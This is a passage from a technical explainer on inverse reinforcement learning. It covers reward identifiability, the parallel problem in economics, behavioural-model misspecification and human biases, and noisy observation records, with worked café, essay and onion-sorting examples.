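Once β is known, shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. The optimality model leaves much more open:

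| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, taking every best action sometimes | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Which policies are optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy, β known | Shaping and redistribution | How much better one policy is than another |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy, β unknown | Shaping, redistribution and scale | The ranking of all policies |

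A noisy demonstrator can therefore reveal more about rewards than a perfect one. If Alice is optimal and always stops at the café, the stop might be worth 0.01 or 100. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and stops on 73% of mornings, it must be worth 1. But this estimate is reliable only if the exponential formula accurately describes how she chooses.

The first row of the table assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least occasionally. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, unless the demonstrator takes every action. Without the assumption, the observer can't tell whether an action the demonstrator never takes is worse than the chosen one or equally good, so the data don't even determine which policies are optimal.

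An optimal demonstrator may also never visit parts of the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in those parts are almost unrestricted, as long as they don't make a visit worthwhile. Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy demonstrators take every action with nonzero probability, so an unlimited record of their behavior covers every state they can reach.

Both models leave the reward ambiguous in the same ways, but they can give different rewards for the same policy, as in the example of the map with three equal paths. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for the causal entropy model to continuous states and actions. When the transition probabilities and starting conditions are fixed, the reward is identifiable up to shaping and changes on events of probability zero.

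### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit a maximum causal entropy policy. They assume that the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the next state, and that the observer knows γ, β and the transition probabilities. With β written out, the policy from the soft Bellman equations is

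$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)]\big).$$

Taking logarithms, writing out the Q-value and calling the soft value function v gives

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Every reward that produces the policy must have this form. The policy fixes the first term, but it doesn't fix v.

In fact, the observer can choose any v at all. Define R by the formula for some arbitrary v, and try v as the value function. The Q-value of each action is then (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). The soft Bellman equation requires v(s) to equal

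$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp\big(\log\pi(a\mid s) + \beta v(s)\big) = v(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = v(s),$$

which it does, because the probabilities add up to 1. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the true value function for this reward, and the policy is π.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n remain free. For example, setting v to zero everywhere gives R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s). Under this reward, the demonstrator gains nothing by planning ahead. Any policy that gives every action some probability can be explained this way, even if the demonstrator did plan ahead.

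Cao and colleagues illustrated the problem with a random environment of 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the algorithm the exact policy and transition probabilities, which ruled out sampling error, and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward.

### Observing a second environment

The policy combines immediate reward with the value of future states. Observing the same preferences under a different discount factor can separate the two, as the café example shows. Let x be the extra reward for driving to the café instead of straight to work, and y the reward for driving from the café to work. With β = 1, the log-odds that Alice stops at the café are x + γy.

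At γ = 0.9, both observers' rewards give 1. At γ = 0.7, the first still gives 1 but the second gives −8 + 7 = −1, so the first observer predicts that she stops on 73% of mornings and the second predicts 27%. Her choices under both discount factors give two equations, which determine x and y. The observer still can't tell whether the same amount should be added to the rewards of both her options at home, but adding it wouldn't change her choice.

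In general, suppose a second policy π̃ comes from the same reward under a discount factor γ̃ and transition probabilities P̃, with value function ṽ. Setting the two formulas for R equal gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)} = \tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s') - v(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

There is one equation for each state-action pair and only two unknowns for each state. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this requirement in terms of shaping. The reward is not identifiable if some non-trivial change to it counts as shaping in both environments, because the change would then leave both policies the same.

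When Cao and colleagues gave their algorithm two policies, one for a discount factor of 0.95 and one for 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. Two similar discount factors would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the recovered reward would be very sensitive to errors. In the café example, y is the difference between the two log-odds divided by the difference between the discount factors. If the log-odds difference is off by 0.1, the estimate of y is off by about 0.15 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.25, but by 10 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

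Changing the roads is usually easier than changing someone's discount factor, but the theorem requires each action to have the same reward in both environments. That requirement fails if the reward for choosing the motorway depends on whether Alice then hits a jam. The observer can often avoid the problem by treating the jam as a separate state with its own reward.

An observer with only one environment has to restrict the reward instead, for example by assuming that it depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that this can be enough, for example if every outcome is certain and a chain of one-step alternatives links all the states. When outcomes are random, their simplest condition requires each state to have as many sufficiently different actions as there are possible next states. Alice's original commute fails this test because at home she has two actions but three possible next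 states (a clear motorway, a jam and the first coastal stretch).

A known deadline can help too, if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the final reward. As the deadline approaches, the demonstrator has fewer future steps to consider, so changes in its choices help the observer separate immediate from later rewards.

### The same problem in economics

Economists encountered this ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the old engine, which became more expensive to run as its mileage grew, or pay for a replacement. Rust used these decisions to estimate how Zurcher weighed the costs.

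Buses with the same mileage did not always get the same treatment. Rust's model attributes this to random shocks, which the researcher doesn't observe, to the reward of each action. Rawat and Rust's match between hidden information and deliberate randomness holds when these shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail. The reward formula is then the same as in maximum causal entropy IRL, and it leaves the same function v free.

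Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published the corresponding result in economics in 2002, almost two decades before Cao and colleagues. They showed that choices don't determine the rewards even when the researcher knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. Economists usually deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. If that action is a₀, the formula above becomes

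$$v(s) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a_0\mid s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_0)\,v(s').$$

This gives one linear equation per state, with a unique solution for v, and v then determines all the other rewards.

The solution is only as accurate as the assumption about a₀. Suppose an old engine's scrap value falls as its mileage rises, but the researcher sets the reward for replacement to zero at every mileage. The estimates will then include the lost scrap value in the cost of running the bus for another month. This doesn't affect predictions while the buses keep to their usual routes. If the company halves the buses' monthly mileage, the true loss halves too, but the estimated cost still includes the old amount.

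Rawat and Rust observe that economists mainly want to predict the effects of new policies, whereas IRL researchers mainly want to train agents from demonstrations. The ambiguity therefore matters to an economist forecasting the effect of an untried tax, but it may not matter to an engineer whose robot will work where the demonstrations took place.

### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless for most purposes if the environment does not change. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, any reward that fits unlimited data ranks all policies correctly, so a machine can use that reward to imitate the demonstrator or to find a better policy.

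The ambiguity can become harmful when the transition probabilities change. In the original commute, a driver who doesn't care about the sea view gets a reward of −1 for every ten minutes of driving, so the motorway has a Q-value of −1.062 and the coast road −1.71. Suppose instead that driving on a clear motorway has a reward of 0 for this driver, while ten minutes in a jam has a reward of −5.9. With jams on one morning in five, the motorway's Q-value is again 0.9 × 0.2 × (−5.9) = −1.062, so an observer can't use any log of these commutes to distinguish the two rewards.

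If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to one in two, the motorway's Q-value falls to −1.305 under the first reward and −2.655 under the second. The coast road stays at −1.71, so the motorway is still the better choice under the first reward, but the coast road is better under the second. The choices differ because the last term of R in Cao and colleagues' formula averages v over the next states using the old transition probabilities, and it no longer cancels when those probabilities change.

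*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that even a tiny change removes the guarantee. If the transition probabilities change for a single state-action pair, two rewards that both fit the old data can come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite orders in the new environment. The same can happen if the discount factor changes, as long as actions have some effect on the next state. In the café example, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 changes the comparison by only 0.01 times the potential, but the potential has no upper limit.

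These worst cases depend on allowing every possible reward. An observer who already knows that ten minutes in a jam is as bad as ten minutes on a clear road can rule out the −5.9 and then identify how much Alice values the view. But the prediction under roadworks then depends on that extra knowledge as well as on the log.

An observer who can choose the environments will learn more from some than from others. After watching Alice on many ordinary mornings, the observer knows the motorway's average value when jams occur 20% of the time. Watching her when they occur 21% of the time adds little, but watching her when they occur 50% of the time helps to separate the value of a jam from that of a clear road.

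Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm. They assume a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with a known β and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The observer has a fixed list of environments and can request demonstrations in any of them. The algorithm first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn until its estimate of the weights is reliable. It then calculates how strongly behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the weights, compares this with what earlier demonstrations have revealed, and requests the next demonstration in the environment that should add the most new information about the weights.

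After n rounds, the reward lost by acting on the estimate in the worst environment on the list is guaranteed to be at most proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. A longer list can lengthen the first phase, but in the experiments a much shorter first phase than the theory requires was enough. With up to five times fewer demonstrations, the algorithm learned rewards that transferred as well as those of competing methods.

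For environments not on the list, Villin and colleagues prove the same rate plus an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. This error comes from the parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any listed environment. For example, if the coast road is closed in every environment on Alice's list, no number of demonstrations will show how much she values the view.

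## Demonstrators whose mistakes do not fit the model

The results on ambiguity assume that the demonstrator chooses exactly as the observer's behavioural model describes. Real people seldom do. They put things off, misjudge how long a task will take and rely too much on luck. An observer whose model leaves out these habits will attribute the resulting behaviour to the reward. Researchers call this misspecification, meaning that the assumed link from reward to behaviour differs from the true one.

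### A student who puts things off

Suppose a student named Clara has an essay due the morning after next. She can write it tonight, for a reward of −4, or tomorrow night, for a reward of −6 because she will have to work into the early hours. Her discount factor is 0.9, so tonight she values the later option at 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4. Writing tonight is better by 1.4.

If Clara is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she puts the essay off 20% of the time. These slips fit the model, so an observer who knows β and the cost of an ordinary evening can infer the correct cost of 6 from the 20% rate. Observing more essays makes the estimate more precise.

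Now suppose Clara gives extra weight to the present by counting every future cost at half its size, on top of the usual discounting. The late night then seems to cost only 2.7, and she puts the essay off 79% of the time. An observer who still assumes the Boltzmann-rational model will conclude that a late night costs her 3, less than an ordinary evening. After 100 essays, the observer would be 95% sure that the cost lies between about 2.5 and 3.5. An assistant that acted on this estimate would keep Clara from starting anything until the night before it was due.

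Maximum-entropy IRL gives the same answer, since the two models agree when there is only one decision. In both, a frequent choice counts as evidence that the option is valuable. Random slips do no harm because the formula already accounts for how often they should happen. But a habit that pushes choices the same way every time looks just like a preference, and more data only makes the observer more confident that it is one.

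Clara's habit is a simple form of what economists call hyperbolic discounting. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual evidence for it. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, some take the $100. An agent with an ordinary discount factor would never change its mind like this.

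Guessing the wrong bias can be as bad as ignoring bias. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A machine that attributes this behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

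### Which mistakes each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which mistakes each standard model can absorb. Let f be the behavioural model the observer assumes and g the one the demonstrator really follows. A demonstrator with reward R\* produces the policy g(R\*). Given unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward R_h that would produce the same policy under the assumed model, so that

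$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model f is robust to g if R_h is close enough to R\* for every possible R\*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The weaker requires R_h to have the same optimal policies as R\*. The stronger requires R_h to rank all policies in the same order as R\*, which matters when a machine cannot carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest. They also require that the demonstrator never does anything that is impossible under the assumed model.

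The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification by either standard. If a mistake changes the set of actions the demonstrator takes in some state, a different reward would make exactly those actions optimal, and the observer infers that reward. In the ten episodes, for example, a single trip to B made A and B look equally good.

The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust. It recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, even if the frequencies don't follow the exponential formula. Suppose Alice takes the better road on 60% of mornings, however much better it is. An observer who assumes β = 1 will always infer a difference of 0.41 between the roads, which is usually the wrong size but favours the right road. This doesn't apply to Clara, because she chooses the worse option most often.

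By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust only to a wrong β, which changes the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking of policies.

The maximum causal entropy model also ranks all policies correctly only if the observer misjudges nothing except how random the demonstrator is. Its tolerance by the weaker standard is harder to describe, because a demonstrator who follows this model may take a suboptimal action most of the time. On the map with three paths, for example, a path that is better than the other two by 0.3 still attracts only 40% of the traffic, and the other 60% goes to the fork. Skalse and Abate place the model between the other two models.

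### An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2024 Skalse and Abate showed that a small error in either can do a great deal of harm, though they had presumed a year earlier that the harm would be small.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards at distance 0 rank all policies the same way, rewards at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one, and actions have some effect on what happens next, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true reward under any of the standard models.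 The same holds if the observer has the wrong transition probabilities for a single action in a single state. Published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary fairly widely, so the error in the assumed discount factor may not be small in practice.

The result about discounting comes from potential shaping. In the café example with β = 1, the log-odds that Alice stops for coffee are x + γy, where x is the extra reward for driving to the café and y is the reward for driving on to work. Suppose her true rewards are x = 1 and y = 0 and her true discount factor is 0.89, so she stops on 73% of mornings. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and looks for rewards with x + 0.9y = 1. One candidate is x = −179 and y = 200, since −179 + 180 = 1. But with Alice's true discount factor, these rewards give −179 + 178 = −1, so the best policy is to drive past the café.

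A smaller error only calls for larger numbers. If the true discount factor is 0.8999, rewards of −17,999 and 20,000 have the same effect.

Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect through redistribution. Suppose the reward for taking the motorway depends on whether Alice then hits a jam, and the observer puts the chance of a jam at 20% when it is 21%. The observer's value for the motorway is off by 0.01 times the difference between the two rewards, and that difference has no upper limit.

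These theorems describe the worst case, so one troublesome pair of rewards rules out a guarantee even if the observer would do well for nearly every reward a person might have. A sensible prior would also favour rewards of 1 and 0 over −179 and 200. If all rewards lie between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifts the comparison at the café by at most 0.1. A shift that small could reverse a preference of 0.05, but not one of 1.

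The harm also depends on how the inferred reward is used. An observer who uses a discount factor of 0.9 both to infer the reward and to plan on the same roads would still send Alice to the café. The odd reward and the wrong discount factor together reproduce the differences between her Q-values, so the two errors cancel. They no longer cancel if someone later corrects the discount factor or uses the reward on other roads.

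Restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem altogether. For instance, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, which any finite sample will contain. If Alice prefers the coast road by 0.01 and β is 1, she takes it 50.25% of the time. If she prefers the motorway by 0.01, she takes the coast road 49.75% of the time. The two rewards are opposites, but the policies are almost the same. Skalse and Abate concede that this is not very worrying on its own, since it concerns people who barely care which road they take. But requiring every reward to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can consist mostly of large shaping terms that cancel out and still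 contain only a tiny preference.

### When small errors stay small

In practice, observers often fit only a few parameters, which leaves less room for such surprises. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the behavioural model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the true and assumed models give to the demonstrator's actions. It is zero when the models agree.

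They first show that a tiny divergence can still ruin the inference. Suppose a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is $a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so people with θ near 1 like high numbers. The person picks 0.9, and an observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers very close to 0.9. If that range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the assumed model is almost exactly right. Yet an observer who knew about the quirk would infer that θ is near 0.

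Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, such a demonstrator exists for any data set, any assumed model and any divergence above zero. The squared error in the reward parameters can then exceed half of its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator must deviate from the model at exactly the observed actions.

Their more hopeful theorem adds an assumption called strong log-concavity. It says that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error then satisfies

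$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where θ\* and π\* are the true parameters and policy, θ̃ is the estimate and π̃ is the assumed policy. The average is over the states the demonstrator visits. A better behavioural model therefore guarantees a better bound on the reward error. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

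Under this assumption, raising the reward for an option someone already prefers never reverses their preference. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, a higher reward for chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this seemingly harmless assumption.

For a wrong discount factor, they show that the divergence is at most

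$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\rvert,$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this comes to about 3.6. A model could reach that figure by giving less than a 3% chance to an action the demonstrator always takes, so the bound is very loose.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three small gridworlds, a demonstrator could go past lava to a distant goal of unknown reward or stop at a nearer place with a reward of 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the observer's model included neither flaw. The error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers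 a spacecraft down to a landing pad. There, the observer had to infer where the pad was.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this policy into the assumed model, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

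Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, so the observer could not adjust a second reward to compensate for an error in the first. The café example allowed that adjustment, which produced the −179 and 200. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. They also point out that two sets of parameters can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. The two groups largely address different questions. An observer can expect small modelling errors to do limited damage if the form of the reward is already known, but not if any reward is allowed.

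### Experiments with biased demonstrators

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares many biases under the same conditions. It uses simulated demonstrators because nobody knows the true reward behind a real person's behaviour. Each one plans with a modified version of the usual equation for optimal values. A short-sighted demonstrator looks only a few steps ahead, an optimist inflates the probability of good outcomes, and a loss-averse one gives extra weight to negative rewards. Others discount hyperbolically, misjudge how much control they have, choose with Boltzmann noise or care mainly about the best moment of an experience.

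The main test used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact posterior. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward, so lower is better.

Observers who treated a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational did very badly, and in some cases would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their prior. The observer's choice of model mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had. In one gridworld, a demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would do this only if the distant reward were not much larger, so the observer mistakenly infers that the distant reward is not much larger.

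An approximate model of the bias was often enough. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even observers who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount factor, did better than those who ignored short-sightedness.

Biased demonstrators could also reveal more than perfect ones. When the observer had the correct model, every type of bias except the one based on loss aversion had some setting that led to better inferences than optimal behaviour did. Chan and colleagues found the same in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the observer considered four possible rewards:

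| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss of the posterior | Similarity of a single best estimate to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing about its reward, because it merged between the same two cars whatever the reward was. The observer's log loss for this driver was close to 1.386, the loss from guessing among four equally likely rewards. Drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The observer could infer their preferences from this difference, but only if its model included the driver's horizon.

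Some evidence suggests that modelling a bias helps with real people too. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people plan in large chunks. Someone crossing a city may choose a taxi over walking without considering a friend's bicycle, and an observer shouldn't conclude that this person enjoys sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan extended Bayesian IRL so that the demonstrator chooses among ready-made routines as well as single actions. The observer sees only the actions, so it has to add up the probabilities of every combination of routines that could have produced them.

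The extended model was much better than standard Bayesian IRL at predicting players' targets in Wikispeedia, a game in which people try to reach a particular Wikipedia article by clicking links. It kept an advantage when the observer had only a vague idea of the available routines. However, the number of combinations can grow exponentially, which limits the method to small problems.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

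Researchers have built other specific biases into IRL by hand. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions work by Evans and colleagues on hyperbolic discounting and by Singh and colleagues on attitudes to risk. But people have many biases, some probably undiscovered, so it would be convenient to learn both the biases and the reward from the same behaviour.

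Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot settle both. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's policy is the result of a planner applied to a reward. The planner turns what the person wants into what the person does, and it contains all of their biases.
2. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy will do.
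3. Observing the policy therefore rules out no reward at all, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Any planner and reward that fit must together contain enough information to compute the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs add almost nothing to the policy, which makes them about as simple as any explanation can be.
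5. Reversing the sign of every reward, and making the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, gives a pair that fits equally well and is almost equally simple.

Clara's 79% shows how varied the explanations can be. Each row of this table predicts it exactly:

| How Clara decides | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | An ordinary evening's work costs 4 and a late night costs 3 |
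| Counts future costs at half their size | An ordinary evening's work costs 4 and a late night costs 6 |
| Expects late nights to be half as bad as they are | An ordinary evening's work costs 4 and a late night costs 6 |
| Thinks only about tonight | Putting the essay off earns 1.3 and nothing else matters |
| Follows a habit regardless of reward | Nothing |
| Favours whatever has the lower value | An ordinary evening's work earns 4 and a late night earns 3 |

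The consequences for a machine that tries to help could be severe. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy the machine follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour. Seeing the demonstrator in more environments reduces the ambiguity from reward shaping, but does not necessarily reduce this one.

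The claim about simplicity is the most open to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, which depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program. They reply that any reasonable language would describe the absurd pairs briefly, but nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable language, and they present this part as semi-formal. The argument about reversed signs requires weaker assumptions. Reversing a sign takes very little code in any ordinary language, and since the two pairs always predict the same behaviour, no amount of data can favour either.

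### Learning a bias with extra assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often judge each other irrational and often agree in those judgments, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour they see. An observer needs such assumptions too. One proposal would narrow down the possible planners by treating biases as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to be extremely difficult in practice, and it also assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

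Shah and colleagues tested two other sets of assumptions. In both, the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. That alone still allows the reversed signs, so one set adds that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and the other adds that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. The second set uses the known rewards to estimate the whole planner, rather than only the number β, as in the calibration step of Ghosal and colleagues.

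Their planner was a neural network whose structure imitates the step-by-step calculation of values. When some rewards were known, they first trained the network to turn those rewards into the demonstrator's policies. They then fixed the network and adjusted the unknown rewards until its output matched the behaviour in the remaining tasks. When no rewards were known, they trained the planner and the rewards together while pulling the planner towards optimal behaviour. The simulated demonstrators moved around small grids and included hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and planners who were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them.

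Learning the planner led to better rewards than relying on a wrong assumption about it. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Even when some rewards were known, an observer did better with exact planning and a slightly wrong model of rationality than by learning the planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future observers would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases. The experiment doesn't show how well the approach would work with a more accurate network.

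Other kinds of evidence can separate explanations that fit the same choices. Suppose Clara has to commit a week ahead to one of the two nights. If she merely overweights the present, she chooses the earlier night 58% of the time, because both nights are now in the future. If she really minds late nights less, she chooses it only 35% of the time. Someone who underestimates how bad late nights are would also choose it 35% of the time, but a convincing reminder of how bad the last one was should cut their delays from 79% to 20%. The reminder would change nothing for someone who really minds late nights less. These tests work because the observer has a short list of plausible planners and assumes that Clara uses the same one throughout. Without that list, the observer could always invent another planner to fit the new answers.

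An observer can also bound the loss from a bias without identifying it. Kim and colleagues' method needs no model of the mistakes. It accepts any reward under which the demonstrator's behavior is within ε of optimal. Clara's habit lowers her reward by about 1.1 per essay on average. If ε is just above that, the method accepts every penalty for a late night from 0 to about 6. That range includes the true value, but the observer can't tell from it whether Clara would be better off starting earlier.

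Villin and colleagues, whose algorithm chooses where to request demonstrations, analyse what happens when the demonstrator doesn't follow their model exactly. They assume that a reward close to the true one would explain the behaviour in every environment on the observer's list. The inferred reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs, apart from sampling error. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the loss from the demonstrator's mistakes.

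A wrong β meets their condition if the error is small, because it only rescales the reward. It still reduces performance here, because their measure of performance includes the entropy bonus. The bound on this loss grows with the square of the relative error, so it is a hundred times smaller when the true β is 10% above the assumed value than when it is double that value. Clara's habit does not meet the condition if the list includes choices a week ahead, because no single penalty for a late night explains both her delays and the commitments she makes in advance.

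## Errors and gaps in the observer's record

Clara really did put off her essays, but an observer can also misjudge someone who chose well, because the record of their choices contains errors or gaps. Lowering β to treat recording errors as extra slips by the demonstrator doesn't model them correctly. β describes slips that become rarer as the stakes rise, while a faulty tracker is wrong just as often when the stakes are high.

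### Swapped roads

Suppose Alice takes the coast road on 95% of mornings and the tracker records the wrong road 10% of the time. The log then shows the coast road on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, of mornings. With β = 1, a split of 95 to 5 means the Q-values differ by ln 19, or 2.94. An observer who trusts the log infers a gap of ln(86/14), or 1.82. A longer log doesn't correct the error. After 1,000 mornings, the observer would be 95% sure the gap was between about 1.6 and 2.0.

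The same tracker would shrink other gaps by other proportions:

| True gap in Q-values | Better action taken | Better action recorded | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 2.18 |

Lowering β to 0.62 would correct the third row, but correcting the first would take a β of 0.79 and correcting the last would take 0.36. No inferred gap can exceed 2.20, because even a driver who never took the wrong road would be recorded as taking it one morning in ten.

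The better of two actions still appears most often in the log, so the observer infers the right optimal policy, and the Boltzmann-rational model meets Skalse and Abate's weaker standard. But the observer can still rank other policies incorrectly. Suppose an assistant can get right either one decision with a gap of 6 or four decisions with a gap of 1 each. The first option is better by 2. But the inferred gaps are 2.18 for the large decision and 0.78 for each small one, so the assistant would choose the second option, which appears to be worth 4 × 0.78 = 3.12.

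### Misread states

Errors in the recorded state can shrink the estimate, and they can also lead the observer to credit the wrong feature. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2023) studies a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person throw the blemished ones into a bin. If the robot's camera doesn't detect a blemish, the person seems to be throwing away a good onion. The robot may also mistake an onion held just above the table for one held up for inspection.

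Suppose 80 of every 100 onions are blemished, and the person bins 95% of the blemished ones and 5% of the good ones. The camera misses 30% of blemished onions but never labels a good onion as blemished. It therefore labels 44 onions as good, 24 of them wrongly. The person bins about 23 of those 24 and one of the 20 that really are good, which is 54% of the onions labelled good. An observer who trusts the labels will conclude that the person slightly prefers to throw good onions away. If only half the onions were blemished, the figure would be 26%, so the inferred preference depends on the share of blemished onions as well as on the person.

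### Treating the truth as hidden

The usual way to handle these errors and gaps is to add a model of the recording process, called an observation model, which gives the probability of each reading for every true state and action. The observer then alternates between inferring the true states and actions from the readings and refitting the reward, a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM).

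With Alice's log, the observer might start by guessing that she uses both roads equally. Since the tracker is wrong 10% of the time, a coast road entry is right with probability 0.9, and a motorway entry was really a coastal trip with probability 0.1. The expected share of coastal trips is 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1, or 79%, and refitting the reward gives a reward gap of 1.31. In the second round the observer already expects Alice to prefer the coast, so the probability that a motorway entry was really a coastal trip rises to 0.29, and the expected share rises to 88%. The next round gives 91%, and the estimate eventually converges to the true 95%.

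For whole trajectories, the probability of a true path ζ given the readings o is

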